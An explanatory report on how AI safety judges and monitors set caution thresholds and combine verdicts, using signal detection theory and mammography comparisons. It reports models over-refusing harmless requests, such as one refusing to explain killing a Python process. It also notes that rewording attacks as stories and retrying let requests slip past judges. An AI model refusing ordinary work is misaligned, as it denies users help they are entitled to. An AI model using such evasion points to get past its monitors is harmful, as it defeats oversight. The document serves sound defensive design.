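# Combining AI safety judges with different caution thresholds

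## What is a safety judge, and what does its caution threshold do?

A safety judge is an AI model, or a small classifier inside one, that scores or labels requests to an AI system for harm and flags those it judges harmful. Some judges screen the request before the main model answers. Others screen the answer, because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful one, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* explains. Depending on the system, it may refuse a flagged request, hold it for human review or pass it to another judge.

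Developers often run several judges on the same request. Each judge has a caution threshold, the score above which it flags the request, so a lower threshold makes a judge more cautious. A developer with two judges can give both the same threshold, or give one a low threshold and the other a high one. Developers may choose different thresholds to combine vigilance with restraint. Whether this reduces mistakes depends on how a threshold affects each judge's errors.

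In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic imagines 1,000 different users sending the message "What common household chemicals can be combined to make a dangerous gas?" Most of them are probably curious or worried about safety, and a few may mean harm. Anthropic thinks the model can probably tell them which chemicals not to mix and why, but should hesitate if asked for detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases at home.

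Suppose two judges screen the question first, and both give it a score of 2 on a scale where a typical harmless request scores 0 and a typical harmful one scores 3. The cautious judge has a threshold of 1.5, so it flags the question. The permissive judge has a threshold of 3, so it clears the question. Their verdicts differ even though their scores are the same. The combination rule, which turns several verdicts into one decision, then determines what the user receives. If the system refuses whenever either judge flags the question, a parent who has just found bleach and ammonia under the same sink gets a refusal. If it refuses only when both flag it, the parent gets an answer, and so does the rare user who wants to hurt somebody.

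### Where the score comes from

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, lists the common kinds of judge: text classifiers fine-tuned to label requests, language models that reason over a written policy, and probes on the internal activations of the model they protect. These kinds differ in how easily a developer can access the threshold.

A fine-tuned guard model is a language model that its developer has trained further, on labelled examples, only to classify text. Meta's Llama Guard models print "safe" or "unsafe" as their first word. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might print next, and *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models adapted to local languages, uses the probability of that first word as the score. With this score, a developer can set the threshold at 5% or 95% instead of relying on the printed word, which reflects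 whatever threshold the training happened to produce.

The guard models in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) offer coarser control over caution. They sort text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the developer chooses whether to treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The team created the controversial label with a method that resembles a mixed panel, a set of judges deliberately given different thresholds. It trained a strict and a loose version of the model on different mixtures of safe and unsafe text, ran both on the same examples, and labeled an example controversial when the two versions disagreed.

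A prompted language model is a general-purpose model with written instructions to act as a judge. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) added a fixed detection prompt to each request, sent both to a Gemini model and took the verdict from its reply. This yields no score, so a developer can change the judge's caution only indirectly, by rewriting the instructions or swapping the model. Judges that write out their reasoning first have much the same limitation, even when the developer looks at their probabilities. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of one reasoning judge's scores were at zero or one. When it was allowed to flag only 1% of harmless text, its detection rate (the share of harmful cases that a judge flags) fell to about a tenth of its previous level. A judge that answered in a single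 pass, without reasoning, produced graded scores, which left room to tune its threshold.

A probe is a much smaller, simple classifier, sometimes just a weighted sum, that developers train on a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. The protected model computes those numbers anyway, so Kramár and colleagues could run their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language-model judge. The probe outputs a number, which the system compares with a threshold the developer has chosen.

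### Two curves and a line

Signal detection theory describes all of these judges. Radar researchers did much of the early work on it, asking how well an operator can tell a real echo from noise. Psychologists later used it to study perception and medical diagnosis.

The theory starts from the fact that scores are imperfect. Most harmless requests score near one typical value and most harmful requests near a higher one, but a few harmless requests score far above their typical value and a few harmful ones far below theirs. Drawn as bell curves, the two groups overlap, and a score in the overlap, like that of the household-chemicals question, isn't enough to tell whether a request is harmful.

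The threshold is a vertical line through both curves, and it creates four outcomes:

- The judge flags a harmful request, which is a correct detection.
- The judge clears a harmful request. If the system then lets it through, the result is a missed harm.
- The judge clears a harmless request, as it should.
- The judge flags a harmless request. If the system then refuses it, the result is a false refusal, and a system with a high rate of these over-refuses.

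The distance between the centres of the two curves, counted in standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's width), is d′, pronounced "d-prime". It measures how well a judge separates harmful from harmless requests, wherever the threshold lies. A tester can work it out from two error counts without ever seeing the curves. If H is the detection rate and F is the share of harmless requests that the judge wrongly flags, then

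d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1, and z of 1% is −2.33. The formula assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide.

Now take a service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its judge gives harmless requests scores centred on 0 and harmful requests scores centred on 3, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 3. With the threshold at 2.33, the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000 a day. It catches about 75% of the harmful ones and misses about 250. Other thresholds give other bargains:

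| Threshold | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 66,700 | 933 | 67 |
| 2.0 | 22,700 | 841 | 159 |
| 2.33 | 10,000 | 750 | 250 |
| 3.0 | 1,350 | 500 | 500 |

Raising the threshold always reduces wrong flags and increases missed harms. In the table, lowering it from 2.33 to 1.5 catches 183 more harmful requests but adds nearly 57,000 wrong flags. If the cautious and permissive judges in the opening example gave each request the same score, they would disagree on every request scoring between 1.5 and 3, which comes to about 65,000 harmless requests and 433 harmful ones each day.

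A judge's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots its detection rate against the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the judge to another point on the same curve. To make fewer errors of both kinds, the judge needs a higher d′, which gives it a better curve. With d′ at 4 and the threshold at 3, the service would wrongly flag 1,350 harmless requests and miss 159 harmful ones, both fewer than with d′ at 3 and the threshold at 2.33. Researchers often summarise a whole ROC curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The area is 0.5 for a coin toss and 0.983 for the judge with d′ at 3.

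### Do real judges behave like this?

In practice, two judges can have different thresholds but nearly the same d′. Kramár and colleagues gave the same detection prompt to two Gemini models and tested them on short cyberattack requests and on harmless security questions chosen to resemble attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14.09% of the harmless questions and missed 8.58% of the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 6.71% and missed 16.01%. By the formula above, d′ is about 2.4 for Flash and 2.5 for Pro. The two models therefore separate attacks from lookalikes almost equally well on this test, but Flash is more cautious, even though nobody set a threshold for either.

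Instructions also mostly move the threshold. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, studied refusals by 13 models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, and the two thresholds differed by an average of a quarter of a standard deviation. In the running example, lowering the threshold from 2.33 by that much would raise wrong flags to nearly 19,000 a day and cut missed harms to about 180. More explicit safety instructions also made the models readier to refuse, but average d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41, which suggests that telling a judge to be careful does very little to improve its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

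A threshold's effect can change even when the threshold itself stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fixed probes' thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model with an updated version. In 10 of their 18 main tests, the rate of wrong flags at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the ROC curve changed by at most 0.0058, so the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, but their scores had shifted relative to the threshold. A shift as large as the worst one would increase the example service's wrong flags from 10,000 a day to about 151,000.

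A d′ of 3 is a reasonable round number, but the evidence for it is limited. Gupta and Tanwisuth estimated 3.02 for Google's open-weight Gemma-4-31B on 850 requests, 3.14 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 2.88 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Smaller and older models scored well below 3, with Llama-3.1-8B at 1.79. The estimates for GPT-6 Astra and Opus are based on at most 30 requests, and all the estimates describe a model's own refusals.

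The d′ figure also depends heavily on which harmless requests one counts. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Flash wrongly flagged only 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, which gives a d′ of about 4.1, compared with 2.4 against the lookalikes. Real traffic is mostly ordinary requests with a few difficult ones, and a single bell curve doesn't capture that mix. Still, the scores roughly follow a bell curve. Karne measured a harm reading inside Gemma-4-31B on 10,000 harmless prompts and found that the threshold that flags 1% of them was 2.1 standard deviations above their average, compared with 2.33 for a perfect bell curve. The threshold that flags 0.1% was at 3.4, compared with 3.09, so a few harmless prompts score higher than a bell curve predicts.

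### Why most flags can be wrong

The base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful, which is 0.1% in the running example. Because it is so low, a judge that wrongly flags only 1% of harmless requests still produces about 10,000 wrong flags a day against 750 right ones, so only about 7% of its flags are correct.

This depends much more on the traffic than on the judge. ToxicChat, a test set of real user prompts from a public chatbot demo, contains roughly 7% toxic prompts, according to Artificial Analysis. With the same judge and threshold, about 85% of flags there would be correct. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a study of probes as safety gates, notes that at a fixed false-blocking rate, more harmless traffic means more false blocks. A judge that looks precise on a test set full of harmful prompts may therefore be much less precise in deployment.

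A wrong-flag rate of 1% is a common standard in research, and both Karne and Shire and Kim use it, but a large service may well tolerate only a much lower rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that Anthropic's production system, which uses more than one judge, refused 0.05% of traffic. That would be 500 requests in a million, compared with the almost 11,000 that the judge in the example flags.

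Because the base rate of harmful requests is low, only about one in 220 of the example's requests that score about 2 is harmful. The household-chemicals question is one of these, even though its score of 2 is closer to that of the typical harmful request than to that of the typical harmless one. Whether the model should answer at those odds depends on the harm in question. Under Anthropic's constitution, some tasks are so dangerous that the model should decline them even if only one user in a million would misuse them, while others are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions. The right threshold therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is as well as on the curves.

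### Breast screening as a comparison

Radiologists who read screening mammograms face the same kind of problem. Few of the women screened have cancer, so even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms. In many programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. They differ in how readily they suspect cancer, so the programme needs a rule for cases where they disagree. Follow-up later shows which women had cancer, so researchers can check how well the rule worked.

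The comparison with mammograms is limited because attackers, unlike tumours, adapt to avoid detection. When Kramár and colleagues had a model rewrite their test attacks as parts of a story, the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed rose from 8.58% to 20.65%. Moving the harmful curve about half a standard deviation towards the harmless one would have the same effect. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Error rates measured on last year's requests may therefore make a judge look better than it is, which is not a problem with last year's mammograms.

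Harm is also partly a matter of policy, so the correct label for a borderline request depends on whose rules apply. The Qwen Team tested its largest guard model in strict and loose modes on two sets of labelled prompts, using F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with both kinds of error. Loose mode did better on ToxicChat, scoring 82.8 against 68.9, while strict mode did better on Aegis, scoring 91.4 against 76.0. The team notes that safety datasets often follow different policies. Some of what looks like a difference in caution between two judges may therefore be a difference in the rules they learned.

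## How cautious should a single judge be?

The best threshold depends on the judge's two curves, how common harmful requests are, and how much worse a missed harm is than a false refusal. A developer who has figures for the last two can calculate the threshold with a few lines of algebra.

Take a judge whose flags lead straight to refusal, and measure every error in false refusals, so that a false refusal costs 1 and a missed harm costs *k*. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

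chance that the request is harmful × *k* > chance that it is harmless × 1

If missing one harmful request is as bad as refusing 100 harmless ones, the judge should flag any request with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being harmful. This threshold can be right even if most of the requests it flags are harmless.

The judge only has a score to go on. What matters about a score is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more often harmful requests get that score than harmless requests do. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful equal the odds before anyone saw the score, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Putting this into the inequality gives the rule for a single judge. It should flag when

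likelihood ratio > (harmless share ÷ harmful share) × (cost of a false refusal ÷ cost of a missed harm)

In the running example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 daily requests are harmful, so the first bracket is 999. The harmless scores centre on 0 and the harmful ones on 3, and for such curves the likelihood ratio at score *x* is e^(3*x* − 4.5). It equals 1 at a score of 1.5, halfway between the curves, and grows about twentyfold with each further point. Solving for the score gives

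threshold = 1.5 + ln(999 ÷ *k*) ÷ 3

| A missed harm is as bad as | Flag when the likelihood ratio exceeds | Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused | False refusals a day | Missed harms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false refusals | 100 | 3.03 | 49% | 0.12% | 1,200 | 514 |
| 100 false refusals | 10 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% | 11,700 | 232 |
| 1,000 false refusals | 1 | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 66,700 | 67 |

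The household-chemicals question scored 2, and about one in 220 requests with that score is harmful. By this rule the judge should refuse it only if a miss is worse than about 220 false refusals.

Nobody knows *k* exactly, but a rough estimate is enough. Doubling *k* lowers the threshold by only 0.23, and the total cost changes slowly near its minimum. If the true value is 100, a guess of 50 or 200 raises the total cost less than 10% above its minimum. A guess of 10 raises it by about half, and a guess of 1,000 more than doubles it.

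A developer who accepts a guard model's default cut-off implicitly chooses a value of *k*. Suppose the model was trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and reports accurate probabilities for that mixture. Its default cut-off of 50% then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1, which is the best setting for the example's traffic only if a missed harm is as bad as 999 false refusals.

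### Rare harms and severe harms

The best threshold is higher when harmful requests are rarer, because more of the requests with high scores are then harmless. If only 100 of the million daily requests were harmful and a miss were still as bad as 100 false refusals, the best threshold would rise from 2.27 to 3.03, and the judge would catch 49% of the harmful requests instead of 77%. Making the harm ten times worse would lower the threshold by the same amount, so a harm that is ten times rarer and ten times worse leaves the threshold unchanged.

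Categories of harm need different thresholds because they differ in how common harmful requests are and how bad it is to miss one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 1,000 seeks help with petty fraud, and missing it is as bad as 10 false refusals. Suppose one in 100,000 seeks help with a biological weapon, and missing it is as bad as 100,000 false refusals. If d′ is 3 for both, the best threshold is 3.03 for fraud and 1.5 for weapons, even though weapons requests are a hundred times rarer. Anthropic's view that a model should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million would misuse them implies a *k* of about a million for those tasks.

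Even at its best threshold, a judge may refuse too many harmless requests. At 1.5, the weapons judge in this example would refuse 6.7% of all harmless traffic, which few services could accept. Raising d′ to 5 would cut that to 0.6% and let the judge catch more than 99% of the weapons requests. This may be more achievable than it sounds, since most requests have nothing to do with pathogens and are easy to clear. The judge's task is much harder for harmless requests that do concern pathogens, such as a student's questions about vaccines.

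### The weights in the Gemini probe paper

Kramár and colleagues had to put numbers on how bad each kind of error is when they set the thresholds of their Gemini probes, which are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for wrongly flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack and 2 for wrongly flagging harmless security questions that look like attacks.

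The weights of 50 for false refusals of ordinary requests and 5 for missed attacks multiply error rates, not numbers of requests. They amount to flagging a request when the likelihood ratio exceeds 10, as in the middle row of the table above. Ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so a single missed attack counts more than a single false refusal. It counts about 100 times as much if one request in 1,000 is an attack, and about 1,000 times as much if one in 10,000 is. Kramár and colleagues give the rarity of attacks as one reason for the weights. They also want the probes almost never to flag ordinary prompts, but accept occasionally flagging look-alikes.

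Kramár and colleagues may consider refusing a security professional as important as refusing anyone else, despite the low weight on look-alikes. With weights of 2 for look-alikes and 50 for ordinary requests, each refusal counts equally if look-alikes are 25 times rarer than ordinary requests. If they are rarer still, refusing a look-alike counts for more. The weight of 2 didn't affect the thresholds, because the data used to set them contained no look-alikes. It only affected the score that Kramár and colleagues used to compare finished classifiers.

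They didn't derive the weights from a theory of how much harm each error does, either. In an earlier version they gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which made the cut-off ratio 50 instead of 10. They found the miss rates extremely high and changed the weight to 5. For the probe they selected for further experiments, the change cut missed attacks from 16.71% to 8.58% but raised wrong flags from 0.21% to 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts and from 2.01% to 6.71% on harmless security questions. Testing a weight before settling on it is sensible when nobody can state the right one in advance, though the choice then depends on which errors the developer measures.

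### How many false alarms is a found cancer worth?

Breast screening researchers have tried to estimate the equivalent of *k* in several ways. In *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013) inferred it from what radiologists do, assuming that they already work at the best point on their ROC curve. The slope of the curve at that point equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold, so they could use the slope and the share of women with cancer to solve the formula for the equivalent of *k*. Their preferred estimate was that detecting a cancer is worth 162 times as much as correctly clearing a healthy woman. Other reasonable choices about the data and the curve gave figures from 66 to 227.

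In the running example, a *k* of 162 would put the threshold at 2.11, where the judge catches 81% of harmful requests and refuses 1.8% of harmless ones. But the estimate is reliable only if its assumption holds. If radiologists flag too many mammograms because they fear lawsuits, for example, the method will overestimate how much they value finding cancer.

Dutch practice implies a much lower figure. In *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026), 21 radiologists scored how suspicious each mammogram looked as part of their normal work. The final data covered 40,829 readings and the cancers diagnosed over the next two years. The radiologists flagged 2.26% of the readings. The researchers estimate that flagging one percentage point more would find another 0.29 cancers per 1,000 readings, or one for every 34 extra flags. Flagging one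 point less would miss 0.65 cancers per 1,000 that are now found, or one for every 15 flags saved. They conclude that the present threshold is about right, because cancer detection levels off there as flagging increases.

But we can't work out how many false alarms a found cancer is worth from where a curve levels off. Abbey and colleagues' reasoning implies that the Dutch threshold is optimal only if a found cancer is worth between 14 and 33 false alarms. If a programme valued a found cancer at 162 false alarms, its radiologists should flag more cases. In the example service, increasing *k* from 15 to 162 would lower the threshold from 2.90 to 2.11 and raise the detection rate from 54% to 81%.

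Van der Waal and colleagues call the right range a matter of policy. They cite American studies that put the optimal recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, at 12–14% and 7–9%, while the Dutch target is below 2.5%. That gap comes partly from differences in the women screened, the interval between screens and the radiologists' training, not only from different values.

Researchers have also asked women directly, often with choice experiments, in which women choose between hypothetical screening programmes and researchers infer what they would trade. Sicsic, Pelletier-Fleury and Moumjid (2018), in *Women's benefits and harms trade-offs in breast cancer screening*, surveyed 812 French women aged 40 to 74 this way. On average, the women would accept 47.8 false positives to avoid one death from breast cancer, but the median was 27.2, so a minority with a very high tolerance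 pulled the average up. Vass, Rigby and Payne, in *Investigating the Heterogeneity in Women's Preferences for Breast Screening*, got a far lower figure from 1,018 women, who would accept an average of 1.72 extra unnecessary follow-ups for each extra cancer detected.

That last figure describes a small change to a programme, and women may accept many more false alarms when the alternative is no screening. The *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* reports, from what appears to be the same experiment, that over 60% of the women would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer, which is between six and seven false alarms per cancer detected.

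Asking about tolerance in the abstract produces much larger numbers. In an American survey of 479 women, 63% considered 500 or more false positives per life saved reasonable, and 37% would tolerate 10,000 or more. Counting per life saved should give higher figures than counting per cancer found, since not every cancer that screening finds would have been fatal. But the French women also answered per death avoided, and their median was 27.2. The answers seem to depend heavily on how researchers ask, and I would not expect a survey of AI users to produce a firmer number.

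### What false refusals cost

A false refusal usually leaves one person without an answer, and that person can often rephrase the question. The refusals can still be absurd. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes a Llama-2 model that refused to explain how to kill a Python process, a routine way to stop a program, because it would not help harm "any living being". Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish.

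False refusals affect some groups more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts in a test set about demographic groups, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Assigning a single average harm to each false refusal hides that some users face them far more often than others.

In cybersecurity, a false refusal can also leave people less safe. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones, such as requests to review code for vulnerabilities or to explain how attackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. If a judge blocks a programmer who is trying to find a flaw, the flaw may remain open to attackers, who could then cause the kind of harm the judge is meant to prevent.

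Refusals may also reduce users' trust in a service. In breast screening, according to *The WISDOM Study*, a single false positive can cause distress for up to three years and reduce attendance at later screening by 37%. The evidence on distress is mixed, since the *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* also describes an American study in which the extra anxiety disappeared within a year. But if false alarms do keep women away, some later cancers will be missed. An AI service could face a similar problem if its refusals drive people to a model with weaker safeguards.

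### When many false refusals are worth it

The argument for accepting these drawbacks is that no number of convenient answers would make up for some harms. Anthropic requires stronger safeguards for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kramár and colleagues quote its statement that it could not rule out the need for these safeguards. They also quote Google's finding that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think gives some help at some stages of causing such harm.

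Suppose that answering one harmful request raises the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people by one in 10,000. Such a miss causes one death on average. If each victim loses 40 years of life and a false refusal wastes ten minutes, a miss is as bad as about two million false refusals. This ratio would be much lower if the attacker could easily find the same help elsewhere, and higher if the false refusals mostly affected people who were just curious. Either way, it is far above the 100 or so that might suit petty fraud, so the two categories shouldn't share a threshold.

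The case for caution is stronger because attackers can reword a blocked request and try again. At a threshold of 2.27, the example judge misses 23% of harmful requests. If each rewording got an independent score, an attacker with five tries would get at least one past the judge 73% of the time. At a threshold of 1.5, the figure would be 29%. In practice, the scores are not independent. Honest users can also try again, but they are more likely to give up.

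### Does refusing more make a model safer?

Lowering a judge's threshold catches more harmful requests, but a model that refuses more than another isn't necessarily safer. In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas published an audit of 21 open-weight models, measuring how often each refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated across the models (r = −0.03). The table shows four of the models, with d′ calculated from the two rates by counting every toxic prompt that got no harmful answer as a detection.

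| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 4.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 5.4 |

DeepSeek and Llama differ mainly in caution, so each has a low rate of one error and a high rate of the other. Airavata refuses far more harmless prompts than Llama and still gives many more harmful answers, because it is bad at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Qwen has lower rates of both errors than Llama, but its harmful-answer rate amounts to about one harmful answer across 655 toxic prompts, so its d′ is very uncertain.

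Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the two failures are independent and "do not trade off in any predictable way", but their data don't support so strong a claim. Differences in caution make one error rate rise as the other falls, while differences in d′ make both rise or fall together, so the two effects can cancel across a mixed group of models. In this dataset, whether they cancel depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the correlation between the other 20 models' published error rates is about −0.4. A negative correlation is consistent with a trade-off, but 20 models are too few to establish one.

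The measure of harm is also not very reliable. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models grade the answers, the grades agreed almost perfectly on refusals (r = 0.99) but much less on harmful answers (r = 0.36). The audit also covers only English prompts and leaves out proprietary models.

Even with a correlation of −0.4, refusal rates would account for only about a sixth of the variation in harmful answers. A developer choosing between judges therefore learns little from refusal rates alone, and needs to know how often each judge refuses harmless requests and how often it answers harmful ones, measured on the same set of requests. With a lower threshold, Airavata would refuse some of the toxic prompts it now answers, but it already refuses two in five harmless ones.

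## What happens to errors when two judges' verdicts are combined?

A single judge can reduce missed harms only by increasing false refusals, and vice versa. A second judge adds information about the request, so combining their verdicts can reduce both errors. The size of the reduction depends on the combination rule and on whether the judges make different mistakes.

The calculations in this section assume that the judges' errors are independent. This means judge A is equally likely to miss a harmful request whether or not judge B misses it, and equally likely to flag a harmless request whether or not B flags it. Real judges often make the same mistakes, so the figures are optimistic.

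### Refuse if either flags, or only if both do

As in the formula for d′, H is a judge's detection rate and F its rate of wrong flags. If the system refuses whenever either judge flags, a harmful request gets through only when both judges miss it:

detection rate = 1 − (1 − H of A) × (1 − H of B)

false-refusal rate = 1 − (1 − F of A) × (1 − F of B)

If the system refuses only when both flag, the rates simply multiply:

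detection rate = H of A × H of B

false-refusal rate = F of A × F of B

Suppose the example service adds a second judge as good as the first and gives it the same threshold of 2.33. The two rules then give these results:

| System | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Missed harms a day | False refusals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 75% | 1% | 250 | 10,000 |
| Refuse if either flags | 94% | 2% | 63 | 19,900 |
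| Refuse only if both flag | 56% | 0.01% | 438 | 100 |

The two rules differ only on requests that one judge flags and the other clears. Each day these include about 375 harmful requests and 19,800 harmless ones, or about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one. Refusing them all is worthwhile only if missing one harmful request is worse than making 53 false refusals.

Both judges keep the same thresholds in the last two rows, but the first of these systems is far more cautious than the second because it combines their verdicts differently. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation-checking tools, shows how large this effect can be. It looked up each citation in the same three databases and varied only the number of failed look-ups needed to flag the citation as false. Flagging after any one failure caught 83.5% of the false citations but wrongly flagged 72.9% of the genuine ones. Requiring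 two failures lowered these rates to 41.7% and 20.1%, and requiring all three lowered them to 25.1% and 4.9%.

A judge that can only add refusals can never reduce false refusals, however good it is. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a safeguard that screens AI agents' actions with a set of fixed rules, then has a language-model judge review every action the rules did not block. Contrary to expectations, this combination did not beat the rules alone outright. It cut missed attacks about tenfold, but raised false positives from 2.3% to 9.0% on the paper's own test set and from 2.1% to 4.8% on an independent one.

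If an extra flag may never turn a refusal into an answer, there are only six rules for combining two judges' verdicts. Four of them ignore at least one judge (always refuse, never refuse, follow A, follow B). The other two are to refuse when either judge flags and to refuse only when both do. The number of possible rules grows quickly with more judges. In *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) report 168 such rules for four detectors and 7,581 for five.

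### Majorities and quorums

With thresholds fixed, two equally good judges can't reduce both missed harmful requests and false refusals by voting, but three can. If each judge catches 75% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, a majority vote of the three catches 84% and wrongly flags only 0.03%. Each day, the service would miss 156 harmful requests instead of 250 and refuse about 300 harmless ones instead of 10,000.

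Psychologists have tested such votes on people. In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, Sorkin, West and Robinson (1998) showed each member of a group a noisy display and asked for a yes or no vote on whether it contained a signal. Groups of five or seven did best with a simple majority and worse with stricter rules, as signal detection theory predicted. Sorkin, Hays and West extended the analysis in 2001, again with rules that required more than half the votes, so we can't conclude from either study whether a group should sometimes act on a minority of votes.

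A quorum rule allows this because it refuses a request whenever at least a chosen share of the judges flag it. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows where to set the quorum. In a large group of independent judges, the share that flags a harmful request is close to H, and the share that flags a harmless one is close to F. Any quorum between F and H will separate the two almost perfectly once the group is big enough. A simple majority works only if H is above 50% and F is below it.

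A judge with a well-chosen threshold can often have an H below 50% when harm is rare or false alarms are serious. Marshall and colleagues ran a simulation where a false positive was treated as ten times as bad as a miss. As the group grew, accuracy fell towards 30% under majority voting but rose towards 100% under a quorum of 3.5%.

The example service has the same problem if a missed harm is only as bad as 10 false refusals. A single judge's best threshold is then 3.03, where it catches 49% of harmful requests, while a majority vote of five such judges would catch 47%. If two flags out of five were enough for a refusal, the panel would catch 79% and still refuse only about 14 harmless requests a day.

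Results from radiologists suggest that those numbers are too optimistic. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists, each of whom had worked alone. They drew groups at random, combined the members' verdicts by computer and repeated this 2,500 times. Each time, they set the quorum on half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half.

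On average, a single radiologist flagged 76.2% of the cancers and 33.6% of the healthy cases. Groups of five flagged a case when a set number of members, the quorum, flagged it. With one quorum, they flagged 86.1% of the cancers at about the same false-positive rate as a single radiologist. With a higher quorum, they cut false positives to 22.6% and still found about as many cancers as one radiologist. The groups also outperformed their best member, and the gains from adding readers levelled off at about nine.

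This improvement is real but much smaller than the formulas predict. If the five radiologists had made independent errors at the average rates, a simple majority would have found 91% of the cancers with 21% false positives, and d′ would have risen from about 1.1 to 2.1. The actual groups reached about 1.5, roughly a third of the predicted gain.

### Weighting votes by reliability

A quorum counts every vote equally, which wastes information if some judges are better than others. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, solved this problem for sensors used in surveillance. Their rule treats each verdict as evidence and weights it by how much more often that judge gives it to harmful requests than to harmless ones. In this report's terms:

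- A flag adds ln(H ÷ F).
- A clearance adds ln((1 − H) ÷ (1 − F)), which is negative for any useful judge.
- The system refuses if the total exceeds ln((harmless share ÷ harmful share) ÷ *k*), where *k* is how many false refusals are as bad as one missed harm.

The last line is the cut-off for a single judge, written as a logarithm so that the evidence can be added. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rule is optimal for verdicts that are already fixed, provided the errors are independent and each judge's error rates are known.

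For the two identical judges in the example, a flag adds 4.32 and a clearance subtracts 1.38. A discordant case therefore totals 2.94, which exceeds the cut-off when *k* is above 53. The formula is then equivalent to "refuse if either flags", while below 53 it is equivalent to "refuse only if both flag". This agrees with the count of discordant cases.

The weights matter more when the judges differ in accuracy. Suppose the service keeps one judge with 75% detection and 1% wrong flags, adds two weaker ones with 65% and 10%, and sets *k* at 100. The weighted rule refuses a request if the strong judge flags it or if both weak ones do. A simple majority would answer a request that only the strong judge flags. Each day's errors are equivalent to about 35,000 false refusals with the strong judge alone, 35,400 with the majority and 34,300 with the weighted rule. Adding the weaker judges with equal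 votes is therefore slightly worse than leaving them out, and adding them with the right weights reduces the total by only about 2%.

Wolf and colleagues also found that weighting helped only slightly. They gave each radiologist a single weight based on overall accuracy, so the weights didn't account for whether a flag came from a cautious reader or one reluctant to flag.

Weights can also go out of date when a model update shifts a judge's scores. One judge in the example was 75 times as likely to flag a harmful request as a harmless one. After a shift as large as the worst that Shire and Kim found, it would be only about 6 times as likely. The system would keep treating its flags as strong evidence until someone measured the error rates again.

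### Adding up scores instead of verdicts

Turning a judge's score into a verdict loses information that even perfect weights on the verdicts can't recover. Take two requests in the example service, where both judges have a threshold of 2.33. The first scores 2.2 with both judges, so neither flags it. The second scores 2.4 with one judge and −0.5 with the other, so one flags it. Under the rule "refuse if either flags", the service answers the first request and refuses the second. But two scores just below the threshold are much stronger evidence of harm than one just above it and one far below. About one in 16 requests with the first pair of scores is harmful, compared with one in 27,000 with the second pair.

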